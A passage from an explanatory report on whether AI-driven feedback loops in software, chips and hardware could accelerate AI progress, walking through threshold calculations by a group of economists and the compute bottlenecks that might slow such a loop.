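They add the r values of loops that operate together, so software at 0.7 and chips at 0.5 would accelerate together but not separately. They also warn that the loops share weaknesses. For example, all three would fail if extra intelligence turned out not to help research much. These percentages are judgements from a rough research note, not measurements.

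Even a successful software loop might not last long. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson thought in March 2025 that it would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and might compress as many as ten.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, tried to calculate whether the loop is already strong enough. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

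**return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better software > 1**

They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had each grown about threefold a year. They measured capability with Epoch AI's index, which rises about 6.5 points when effective computation grows 2.7-fold. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5).

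To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4 to the power of 1/16 is 1.09). Passing the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been increasing.

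The inputs are uncertain enough to reverse the result. In one estimate they list, software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, below the 9% gain. If AI made researchers only twice as productive, as the higher answers in a survey of technical workers suggest, the gain would be about 4% per point, below either threshold. Two of the nine economists describe the calculation as very loose and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

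Software feedback may depend on hardware, because AI systems doing research would need computation for experiments, just as human researchers do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists this need and a shortage of training data as reasons software progress might slow.

New methods may also need large computers to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the initial training of language models have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality, but quality counts only up to the amount of compute. With 10 units of compute, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving them from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until developers have more compute.

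A more hopeful explanation for that evidence is that developers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have larger ones every year. If computation stopped getting cheaper, they would have more reason to look for methods that work on the machines they had. The software loop would then slow down but not necessarily stop.
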